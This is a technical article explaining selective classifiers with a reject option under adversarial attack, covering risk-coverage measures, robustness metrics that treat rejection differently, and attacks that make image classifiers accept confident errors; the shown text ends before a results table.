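# Classifiers that can abstain, under adversarial attack

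## What a classifier with a reject option is, and what an attacker can do to it

A selective classifier, or classifier with a reject option, is a machine-learning model that returns either a label for its input or no label. For example, a traffic-sign reader in a car might label a sign only when its confidence is at least 80%, and otherwise leave the decision to the driver. Such models suit tasks in which a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives medical diagnosis and engineering as examples.

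The arrangement protects the driver only if wrong readings come with low confidence. Someone who can alter the camera image can make the classifier give a wrong reading with confidence above 80%.

### Confidence, coverage and risk

A selective classifier has two parts, a predictor h, which is an ordinary classifier, and an acceptance rule. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the rule as a score g that has to reach a threshold τ:

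$$(h,g)(x)=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } g(x)\ge\tau\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The symbol ⊥ stands for an abstention. The most common score comes from the last layer of the network, which produces one number $z_i$ for each class $i$. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the largest share is the confidence. If the numbers for three classes are 3, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.84 and the sign reader answers. If the 3 drops to 2.5, the confidence drops to 0.77 and the reader abstains.

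The reject option comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave the optimal system a "rejection channel" alongside the channels for the characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how such a system's error rate and rejection rate depend on each other.

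*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates Chow's rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold that depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, then answering with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, and abstaining has a lower expected loss whenever p is below 1 − c. A threshold of 80% therefore suits a car in which a wrong reading is five times as bad as a handover.

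The rule assumes true probabilities, and softmax outputs are often poor estimates of them. But Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that only the order of these estimates matters for choosing which inputs to accept. Rabanser and Papernot add that the usual methods for correcting over-confident networks rarely change this order, so they do little to improve a selective classifier.

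Ten readings by the sign reader are enough to show how one measures its performance.

| Row | True sign | Predicted sign | Confidence | Output at τ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | 0.99 | stop |
| 2 | yield | yield | 0.97 | yield |
| 3 | limit 50 | limit 50 | 0.95 | limit 50 |
| 4 | limit 30 | limit 80 | 0.92 | limit 80 (wrong) |
| 5 | no entry | no entry | 0.90 | no entry |
| 6 | stop | stop | 0.86 | stop |
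| 7 | yield | yield | 0.83 | yield |
| 8 | limit 80 | limit 80 | 0.74 | ⊥ |
| 9 | stop | yield | 0.61 | ⊥ |
| 10 | no entry | stop | 0.52 | ⊥ |

Coverage is the share of inputs that get a label, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs, here 1 of 7, or about 14%. Without the reject option, the reader would have been wrong on 3 of 10. With it, the reader hands over three inputs, one of them (row 8) unnecessarily. Row 4 is an accepted error, meaning a wrong label with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

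The risk-coverage curve plots the coverage and selective risk at every threshold. Accepting the rows one at a time from the top gives selective risks of 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14, 0.13, 0.22 and 0.30. Their average, 0.141, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed this measure in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. A lower AURC is better, but a predictor that makes mistakes cannot reach zero, because its mistakes count at full coverage. If all three errors were at the bottom of the table, the AURC would be 0.065. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, Geifman and colleagues' network had a risk of about 29% at full coverage and about 6% when it answered only the half it was more confident about.

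The AURC weights confident errors heavily, which matters when interpreting the results of attacks. If the wrong reading in row 4 had the highest confidence, nothing would change at the threshold of 0.80, but the AURC would rise from 0.141 to 0.324. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to this weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They prefer to divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones. On the ten rows, the same change would raise the average of that quantity over all coverages only from 0.10 to 0.13.

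In practice, someone has to choose a single threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave a procedure that searches for one using labelled examples and returns a bound on the selective risk. They tested it with a target risk of 1% and a failure probability of one in a thousand, on a network with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. On new images, the selective risk was 0.92% at a coverage of 78.6%. The proof assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold, which is not true of an attacker's inputs.

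### Small changes that do the most harm

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a classifier fail. Researchers define "small" by choosing a distance measure and a perturbation budget ε. The attacker may pick any input within distance ε of the original, and these inputs form the ε-ball. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses ε = 0.031 in one of its tests, about 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The ε-ball is a convenient but limited model. For example, it excludes a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

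The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right class, and it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss.
2. Move every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
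3. Pull any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back to that limit.

In symbols, each step is $x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)$, where θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and Π projects the result back into the ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this loop from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points in the ball but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that rare, isolated points of much higher loss might exist.

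The same paper put adversarial training into its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. In practice, PGD perturbs each batch of training images, and the network trains on the results. The formula doesn't include an option to abstain, so a network achieves a low loss only if it gives the right label to every input in the ball.

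PGD can also fail without any sign of it, which makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that this can happen when a network gives the right class a probability very close to 1, because the gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the network's last-layer outputs by a constant doesn't change any predicted label, but on one published defence this alone revealed much lower robustness.

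Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it became one. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to assess more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

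How much an attacker can do also depends on access. A white-box attacker knows the whole network and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, and often builds the perturbation on a similar network, hoping it will also work on the target. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack in their tests and 64% against perturbations from other networks. An attacker facing a selective classifier may also know its acceptance rule. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence, including that rule, is called an adaptive attack.

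Standard AutoAttack ignores that rule. It starts from inputs that the network labels correctly and succeeds as soon as another class scores highest, whatever the confidence. For a selective classifier, this wrongly counts some attacks as successes when the confidence is below the threshold and the classifier would have abstained. It also leaves out inputs like rows 9 and 10, where the network's first guess is wrong but the classifier abstains because the confidence is below the threshold.

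### The three moves

An attacker has three ways to make a selective classifier's output worse. Applied to single rows of the sign reader's table, with made-up confidences after the attack, they have these effects:

| Move | Example | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 7/10 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Correct answer to accepted error | Row 1: "stop" at 0.99 becomes "yield" at 0.90 | 7/10 | 2/7 (29%) |
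| Abstention to accepted error | Row 9: ⊥ becomes "yield" at 0.88 | 8/10 | 2/8 (25%) |
| Correct answer to forced rejection | Row 7: "yield" at 0.83 becomes ⊥ | 6/10 | 1/6 (17%) |

To turn a correct answer into an accepted error, an attacker must push the input over the boundary between two classes, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, and then far enough into the wrong class that the confidence there exceeds the threshold. Confidence is usually low just past the boundary, so the reject option may turn an attack that stops there into an abstention.

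Forcing a rejection is easier than forcing a misclassification, because the attacker only has to lower the classifier's confidence in a correct answer and need not change the label. The harm depends on what happens after an abstention. If a car's traffic-sign reader hands over to the driver when it abstains, one extra handover is a nuisance, but a steady stream of them makes the reader useless. Some measures, such as robust error with detection, do not count forced rejections on perturbed inputs.

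The move from abstention to accepted error deserves the most attention, since abstention is the safeguard and this move removes it exactly where the model was unsure. In row 9 the network already takes a stop sign for a yield sign. The attacker has no boundary to cross and only has to push the input further in the direction in which it already lies. (Row 8 would take more work, because there the low-confidence guess is right and the label has to change as well.)

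Errors are also concentrated among the rejected inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 figures imply that the network's top prediction was wrong for roughly a quarter of the images it rejected and fewer than one in a hundred of those it accepted. An attacker who got every image accepted, without changing any predictions, would raise the risk from 0.9% back to about 6.5%.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attacker can undermine a classifier's abstentions without changing any predicted label. Their attack raises the confidence of wrong predictions and lowers that of right ones, and it shrinks any perturbation that would alter the label. One target was SelectiveNet, a network that learns its acceptance rule together with its labels. A version trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 77.8% of inputs and misclassified 0.67% of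 those, a figure known as its selective risk. Under a white-box attack with a perturbation limit of 0.005, little more than one brightness step per pixel, the selective risk rose to 8.29%. The overall error rate stayed at 6.46%. If all of those errors fell among the accepted 77.8%, the selective risk would be 8.3%, so the network accepted nearly all of its mistakes and abstained almost entirely on inputs it had classified correctly.

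On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same budget raised the AURC of the EfficientNetB0 network from 0.069 to 0.553. After the attack, almost all of the 20% of predictions it was most confident in were wrong. The AURC exaggerates confident errors, but the error rate among those predictions does not depend on it.

An operator may have trouble noticing such an attack. If someone moves row 9 above the threshold and row 7 below it, coverage stays at 7 of 10 and the predictor is still right on 7 of 10, but the selective risk doubles. Standard adversarial training did not help much either in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests.

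Their attack is demanding because the attacker needs the true label of each input, or another accurate model to supply it, to know whether to raise or lower the confidence. An attacker who wants a particular outcome does not need either. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker targeting a lender that grants loans only on confident predictions could simply raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "refuse", whoever the applicant is.

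## When an abstention counts as success: measures of robustness with rejection

Anyone who tests a selective classifier under attack has to decide whether an abstention is a failure. If an attacker alters a "limit 50" sign and the classifier hands over to the driver, it has avoided an error but has not read the sign. Published measures differ on whether to count this as a failure, so the same classifier can look strong or useless depending on the measure.

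The example below runs through all of them. A selective classifier receives 100 clean inputs, labels 85 correctly and 3 wrongly, and rejects 12. Its coverage is 88% and its selective risk is 3 in 88, or 3.4%. An attacker with perturbation budget ε then does the worst it can to each input:

| Output on the clean input | Inputs | Worst outcome under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | Accepted error |
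| Correct | 20 | Forced rejection, by a change of only 0.05ε |
| Correct | 10 | Forced rejection, by a change of 0.5ε |
| Correct | 20 | Still correct |
| Wrong | 3 | Accepted error |
| Rejected | 12 | Still rejected |

### Counting every abstention, or only those on clean inputs

Robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation yields anything but the right label. If f is the whole selective classifier and B(x, ε) is the ε-ball around a clean input x with label y, then

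$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathbf 1\{f(x')\ne y\}\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. In the example, only the 20 inputs in the fourth row count as successes, so the robust error is 80%. A reject option can never lower the robust error, because guessing a label instead of abstaining might give some right answers and could not add errors.

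Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, used a more lenient measure, robust error with detection:

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{f(x)\ne y\}\ \vee\ \max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathbf 1\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

The sign ∨ means "or". An input counts as a failure if the classifier does not label its clean version correctly, or if some allowed perturbation makes the classifier accept the input and mislabel it. Rejecting a perturbed input does not count as a failure, but rejecting a clean one does, because otherwise a classifier that rejected everything would have a perfect score, as Tramèr points out.

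The example now has 35 + 3 + 12 = 50 failures, so the robust error with detection is 50%. Papers often report the complement, robust accuracy with detection, which is also 50% here. The 20 inputs that the attacker can get rejected with a tiny change all count as successes. Counting those rejections as failures would raise the error to 70%.

### A cost that falls with the size of the change

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, proposed a middle course. They reasoned that a classifier should be able to label a slightly perturbed input correctly, so rejecting it should cost a lot. For a heavily perturbed input, rejection may be the best available output and should cost less. Their rejection loss ℓ(r) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the distance r between the perturbed input and the clean one, and that never rises as r grows.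 They used two versions:

- The step loss is 1 for changes up to α₀ε and 0 for larger ones, where α₀ is a chosen fraction of the budget.
- The ramp loss is $(1-r/\varepsilon)^t$. With t = 1 it falls in a straight line from 1 at the clean input to 0 at the edge of the ball, and with a larger t it falls faster at the start.

The total robust loss combines this cost with a cost of 1 for an accepted error, and assumes that the attacker picks whichever perturbation costs the classifier more:

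$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\max\big(\mathbf 1\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\},\ \mathbf 1\{f(x')=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,x'))\big)\Big]$$

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. In the example, the 38 accepted errors and the 12 rejected clean inputs each have a loss of 1. With a step loss at α₀ = 0.05, the 20 tiny-change rejections also have a loss of 1 each and the 10 others have a loss of 0, so the total robust loss is 0.70. With a ramp loss and t = 1, the 20 tiny-change rejections have a loss of 0.95 each and the 10 others have a loss of 0.5 each, so the losses add up to 74 and the total robust loss is 0.74. With t = 4, it is 0.67.

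Since different applications need different rejection losses, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve from which a reader can work out the total for any of them. The curve is

$$s(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\alpha\varepsilon)}\mathbf 1\{f(x')\ne y\}\ \vee\ \max_{x''\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathbf 1\{f(x'')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

for every α between 0 and 1. Within the small ball of radius αε, the classifier has to give the right label. In the rest of the ε-ball it may also abstain. The robustness curve is 1 − s(α), the same information as an accuracy.

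The ends of the curve are the two measures defined earlier, robust error with detection at α = 0 and robust error at α = 1. At α = 0 the small ball contains only the clean input, so the classifier has to label that input correctly and avoid accepted errors everywhere else in the larger ball. At α = 1 the two balls coincide, so the classifier has to label every input in the ball correctly, which already rules out accepted errors. In the example, the curve starts at 50%, jumps to 70% at α = 0.05 and to 80% at α = 0.5, and stays there.

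For a rejection loss that falls from 1 at the clean input to 0 at the edge of the ball, the total robust loss is a weighted average of the curve:

$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell)=-\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,d\ell(\alpha\varepsilon)$$

The weight at each α is how fast the rejection loss falls there. A step loss drops all at once at α₀, so its total is the height of the curve at that point. A ramp with t = 1 falls evenly, so its total is the area under the curve. In the example, that area is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.74, the same as the direct count.

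Estimating one point on the curve requires two searches per input, one for a rejection within αε and one for an accepted error within ε. If either search is weak, the estimate overstates the classifier's robustness.

### What free rejection hid on MNIST

The gap between the left end of the curve and the points just beside it can be very large. Chen and colleagues measured it for confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains a network to give attacked inputs low confidence. They tested the network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, using a perturbation budget of ε = 0.4. They had trained it on perturbations only up to 0.3.

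The CCAT network's robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. Four other methods that could also reject inputs had 0% under the same attack. On clean digits, the CCAT network rejected 1.82% and correctly classified 99.90% of those it accepted.

But on 99.30% of the test digits it rejected some change no larger than 0.02, about five steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The error curve shows how abrupt this is:

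| Largest change whose rejection counts as a failure | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean inputs only) | 24.5% |
| 0.004 | 25.2% |
| 0.02 | 99.4% |
| 0.04 | 100% |

An attacker who only wanted to stop this network from answering could therefore do so on almost every digit with a change that a person would hardly notice. Robust accuracy with detection does not show this weakness, and the method's lead over the other four disappears when rejections of slightly changed inputs count as errors.

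Most of these rejections were probably avoidable. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained network with no reject option kept the right label on 84.7% of digits against every attack tried, even though the changes could be fifteen times as large (up to 0.3). But the 99.30% is a worst-case figure, because an attack searched for the changes. The low rejection rate on clean digits suggests that ordinary variation in handwriting rarely causes a rejection.

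### Accepted errors among inputs that were already rejected

Robust error with detection can also miss an increase in accepted errors. Suppose the attacker in the example raises the classifier's confidence on 9 of the 12 rejected inputs, so that the classifier accepts them and returns wrong labels. The attacker can then obtain accepted errors on 47 inputs instead of 38. Robust error with detection stays at 50%, because those nine inputs already counted as failures when the classifier rejected their clean versions.

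Robust error with detection therefore does not change when an abstention becomes an accepted error. A rejected clean input counts as a failure at every α, so the other points on the curve and the step and ramp losses do not change either.

The requirement that prevents a classifier from scoring well by rejecting everything also causes this. The missing number is easy to calculate using a quantity from a proof by Chen and colleagues, the share of inputs that the classifier rejects when clean and on which no perturbation produces an accepted error. Subtracting this share from the robust error with detection gives the share of inputs open to an accepted error. In the example, that is 50 − 12 = 38 before the new attack and 50 − 3 = 47 after it.

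Without that share, published figures can be ambiguous by as much as the clean rejection rate. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that abstained below a confidence threshold. It rejected 13% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 50%, so the attacker could have caused accepted errors on anywhere from roughly 37% to 50% of images. For the CCAT network on MNIST, which rejected 1.82% of clean images, the uncertainty is less than two percentage points.

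Another remedy is to change the cost of rejecting a clean input. The step and ramp losses both set it at 1, the same as an error. This fits poorly with Chow's rule, which sets the confidence threshold at 1 − c, where c is the rejection cost. When c = 1, the threshold is zero, and abstaining on a clean input never lowers the expected loss. The sign reader's 80% threshold implies a cost of 0.2.

The general formula of Chen and colleagues allows such a penalty. If every rejection adds 0.2 to the loss, regardless of how much the input was changed, the example starts with 38 accepted errors and 42 inputs that end in a rejection. The total loss is 38 + 0.2 × 42 = 46.4, or 0.46 per input. When the nine rejections become accepted errors, the total rises to 47 + 0.2 × 33 = 53.6, or 0.54 per input. The loss now increases because each accepted error adds more to it than the rejection it replaces.

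### Selective risk at a fixed coverage

Another approach is to attack every input and then compute the selective risk on the results. In the example, if the attacker obtains its 38 accepted errors and leaves the other inputs alone, the classifier is wrong on 38 of the 88 inputs it accepts, a selective risk of 43%. If the attacker also gets the nine rejected inputs accepted and misclassified, the selective risk rises to 47 of 97, or 48%.

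Selective risk means little without the coverage, since a classifier can lower it by answering less often. On clean data, the usual solution is to fix one and optimise the other. *SelectiveNet* (2019) defines the best selective model as the one with the lowest selective risk at a given coverage, or the highest coverage at a given selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best acceptance rule for a required coverage. The rule ranks inputs by their probability of error and accepts those below a cut-off, plus a random share of those at the cut-off if needed to reach the exact coverage.

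*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) extends this to attacked inputs. Its stated aim is the lowest adversarial selective risk at a target adversarial coverage, both measured after the attack. To bring coverage in the example back from 97% to 88%, the operator has to raise the threshold until the classifier rejects nine more inputs. If the attacker gave the nine new errors high confidence, the newly rejected inputs may all be correct answers, in which case the selective risk is 47 of 88, or 53%. If the new errors only just passed the old threshold, the higher threshold rejects them again and the risk returns to 43%. So the measure counts a move from abstention to accepted error only to the extent that raising the threshold cannot reverse it.

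It has the practical drawback that an operator normally sets the threshold on clean data and does not know which inputs are adversarial. The selective risk at the threshold in use, reported with its coverage, is closer to what the operator would experience.

The results also depend on the attack. Robust error takes the worst outcome in the ball for each input, whereas adversarial selective risk uses the perturbed inputs that the attack returned, with whatever confidence the classifier gives them. Sournac and colleagues tested mainly with AutoAttack, which in its standard form ignores the acceptance rule.

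Their figures suggest that this matters. They report accepted errors as a share of all inputs, averaged over all coverages, which is the measure Traub and colleagues prefer. For IKL-AT, a recent variant of adversarial training, this was 12.1% under AutoAttack and 14.1% under 100 steps of PGD, on CIFAR-10 with one kind of data augmentation. Yet across their augmentation settings, PGD caused fewer errors than AutoAttack. The classifier was apparently more confident in the errors PGD caused, which made PGD the more damaging attack when the classifier could abstain.

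Sournac and colleagues conclude that higher robust accuracy does not reliably bring better selective behaviour. On the average of clean and attacked inputs, IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%) but had a slightly worse accepted-error average (8.00% against 7.85%). Their detailed results qualify this conclusion, because IKL-AT had the better accepted-error average on attacked inputs in all four augmentation settings and fell behind only on clean inputs. Their evidence that selective behaviour is weak under attack is firmer. With the error rate among accepted inputs held at 5%, three strong methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images. IKL-AT could answer 23%, although it classified about 55% of attacked images correctly. A perfect ranking by confidence would have let it answer about 58% at the same error rate.

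### Whether rejections should cost anything

The argument for penalizing abstentions rests on their consequences. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that rejects a perturbed "speed limit 60" sign. The system may have no suitable response, and a person may have to adjust the speed. If an attacker can cause such rejections at will with invisible changes, the classifier is open to denial of service, and a measure that does not penalize rejection will not reveal this to its operator. Such a measure may also lead developers to choose networks that abstain on inputs they could have labelled correctly, as the MNIST result suggests.

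The case against penalizing abstentions is strongest where a wrong answer is far worse than no answer. Chen and colleagues themselves accept that abstaining is often the much safer choice for a self-driving car. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label gains nothing from a rejection. If a system passes suspicious inputs to a guard or an analyst, rejecting a manipulated input is the desired result. Forced rejections are also hard to prevent entirely, because an attacker who can alter a sign can usually cover it.

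A cost that depends on the size of the change also reflects the harm of an abstention only indirectly. A driver who has to take over is equally inconvenienced whether the attacker changed the pixels by two brightness steps or by twenty. The sliding cost mainly reflects how easily the classifier could have answered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their losses also ignore which input the classifier rejected. Failing to read a stop sign may matter more than failing to read a parking sign.

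The choice of loss can reverse a comparison between classifiers. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Chen and colleagues compared a network that rejects inputs below a confidence threshold with one that rejects inputs whose label changes under a small further perturbation. With a ramp loss and t = 2, the network with the confidence threshold had the lower total robust loss, 0.075 against 0.130. With t = 4, the same network under the same attacks had the higher loss, 0.065 against 0.058. Few operators could say which value of t describes their application.

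Keeping the two kinds of failure separate is safer until someone knows how harmful each is. Some work in learning theory does this. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies learners that receive examples one after another and may abstain. It measures abstention error and misclassification error separately and examines how they trade off. The equivalent for a selective classifier under attack is to report the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an accepted error, the share on which an attacker can force a rejection at each size of change, and the rejection rate on clean inputs. An operator who considers an error five times as bad as a rejection can then apply that ratio directly.

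## Attacks that produce accepted errors

An attacker produces an accepted error by making the classifier assign a wrong label with enough confidence to pass the threshold. Many standard attacks are designed only to produce a wrong label.

### Why crossing the boundary is not enough

An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label ends just past the decision boundary. Two classes have almost equal scores there, so neither can have a confidence much above one half. A selective classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.80 abstains on such an input, so the attack only forces a rejection.

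A traffic sign classifier with three classes shows how much further an attacker has to go to get an error accepted. The logits are the last-layer outputs, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Both signs below are actually stop signs.

| Input | Logits (stop, yield, limit 50) | Top class | Confidence | Output at τ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A, clean | (4, 1, 0) | stop | 0.94 | stop |
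| Sign A, smallest label-changing attack | (2.5, 2.6, 0) | yield | 0.51 | ⊥ |
| Sign A, stronger attack | (1, 3, 0) | yield | 0.84 | yield (accepted error) |
| Sign B, clean | (1.5, 2, 0) | yield | 0.57 | ⊥ |

For sign A, the "yield" logit starts 3 below the "stop" logit and must end 2 above it to produce an accepted error, a change of 5. The smallest label-changing attack produces a change of only 3.1. The network already misreads the clean image of sign B, where the "yield" logit starts 0.5 above the "stop" logit, so a change of 1.5 produces the same accepted error.

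Inputs on which the classifier abstains can therefore be the easiest to turn into accepted errors. This isn't guaranteed, because attackers can change the logits only by changing pixels, and the same change in pixels may move one image's logits much further than another's.

The threshold sets the distance exactly. A wrong class k has confidence of at least τ when

$$z_k-\ln\sum_{j\ne k}e^{z_j}\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

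The right-hand side is 1.39 for a threshold of 0.80 and 4.60 for a threshold of 0.99. A stricter threshold makes accepted errors harder to produce but also causes more rejections on clean inputs. Attack software lets the user choose how far past the boundary to go. The documentation for the *attacks module* in CleverHans, a library of attacks, describes a "confidence" setting. Higher values produce a more strongly wrong label but also a larger distortion.

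### Maximizing the confidence of a wrong class

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, gave the attacker an objective that fits a confidence threshold:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{k\ne y}\ p_k(x+\delta)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class k, and y is the true label. The attack searches the ε-ball for the input on which some wrong class has the highest probability. It can start from a correct answer or from an abstention.

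Ordinary PGD maximizes the usual training loss, which amounts to minimizing $p_y$, the probability of the true class. With two classes, this is the same as maximizing the probability of the wrong class. With three or more, minimizing $p_y$ and maximizing the probability of a single wrong class can conflict. Suppose an attack moves a stop sign to the logits (0, 2, 2), with the true class listed first. The true class has a probability of only 0.06, but the two wrong classes have 0.47 each, so the classifier abstains. At (1, 3, 0), the true class has a higher probability, 0.11, but the classifier accepts "yield" at 0.84. The training loss is higher for the first outcome, although only the second is an accepted error.

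For other acceptance rules, the attacker likewise looks for an input that gets a wrong label and the highest possible acceptance score under the rule in use. Some rules, such as checking whether the label changes under small further perturbations, need their own attacks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors of adversarial inputs often appear effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker knows the detector, so defences need testing against both standard and adaptive attacks.

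Stutz and colleagues also changed how PGD searches. Their version keeps a step only if it raises the confidence in the wrong class, and otherwise reduces the step size. It carries some momentum from one step to the next and returns the best point found. They started the search from the unaltered image as well as from random points, and the unaltered image worked well.

They tested this attack together with six others on networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with ε = 0.03. They set each network's threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly. They measured the share of errors among the inputs that the attacker can get accepted. Unlike robust error with detection, this share rises when an abstention becomes an accepted error.

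| SVHN network | Best single run | Second-best run | Worst case over all 84 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.1% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| CCAT (trained to give attacked inputs low confidence) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 39.1% |

One run is nearly enough to assess the adversarially trained network, but the strongest single run against the CCAT network would have missed two-fifths of the errors. Stutz and colleagues also needed up to 1,000 steps against CCAT, compared with 200 for adversarial training, probably because CCAT trains the network to give almost uniform outputs near the edge of the ε-ball, which leaves the attack little gradient to follow. An evaluation that uses the wrong-class objective can therefore still overstate the robustness of a selective classifier if the search is too short.

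With the same rule for setting the threshold, a normally trained network with no defence had an error of 99.9% on SVHN and 100% on CIFAR-10. Two published detectors that assess inputs using the network's internal activations had errors of 99.0% and 94.1% on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues attacked both with versions of PGD that targeted only the classifier's outputs, not the detectors.

### When an ordinary attack is enough

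Ordinary PGD can use its whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, even after the input crosses the decision boundary. On a vulnerable network, this may push the input deep into a wrong class. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that labels images by matching them with text descriptions, against three strong white-box attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. The attacks changed each pixel by at most one brightness step. On most of 16 datasets, they lowered the entropy of CLIP's outputs, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. CLIP was therefore less uncertain on attacked images than on clean ones, and a threshold on entropy would tend to accept the errors.

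In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), PGD with ε = 0.05 made a detector of AI-generated images label every AI image "Nature", with excessive confidence. The detector has only two classes, so ordinary PGD was already maximizing its confidence in the wrong one.

*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) gives an example of an attack that rejection would have caught. The classifier measures uncertainty with MC dropout, which runs a network several times with different random parts switched off and compares the outputs. The attack changed the label of one image but raised the classifier's uncertainty from 0.222 to 2.454 at ε = 0.02, and to 5.614 at ε = 0.03. This is weak evidence for the defence, because only one image was involved and the attack was not designed to keep uncertainty low.

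In tests by Sournac and colleagues, adversarially trained networks accepted many of the errors that AutoAttack produced, mostly when the networks answered a moderate to high share of inputs. An attack with the wrong-class objective might produce more accepted errors.

### The Attack on Confidence Estimation

The wrong-class objective produces errors that the network would not have made by itself. The attack that Galil and El-Yaniv proposed in 2021, the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), uses only the errors that are already there. For each image, it works as follows:

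1. Ask the target network for its label and compute the gradient of the confidence in that label with respect to the pixels. A white-box attacker computes the gradient on the target network, and a black-box attacker computes it on a substitute.
2. If the label is wrong, move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the confidence. If the label is right, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers it.
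3. Ask the target network for its label again. If the label is the same, the attack is finished. If not, halve ε and try again from the original image, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, leave the image as it was.

The attack needs only one gradient per image, and a black-box attacker never needs to see the target's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv ran it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet against five networks that used the softmax confidence. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where higher is worse for the operator:

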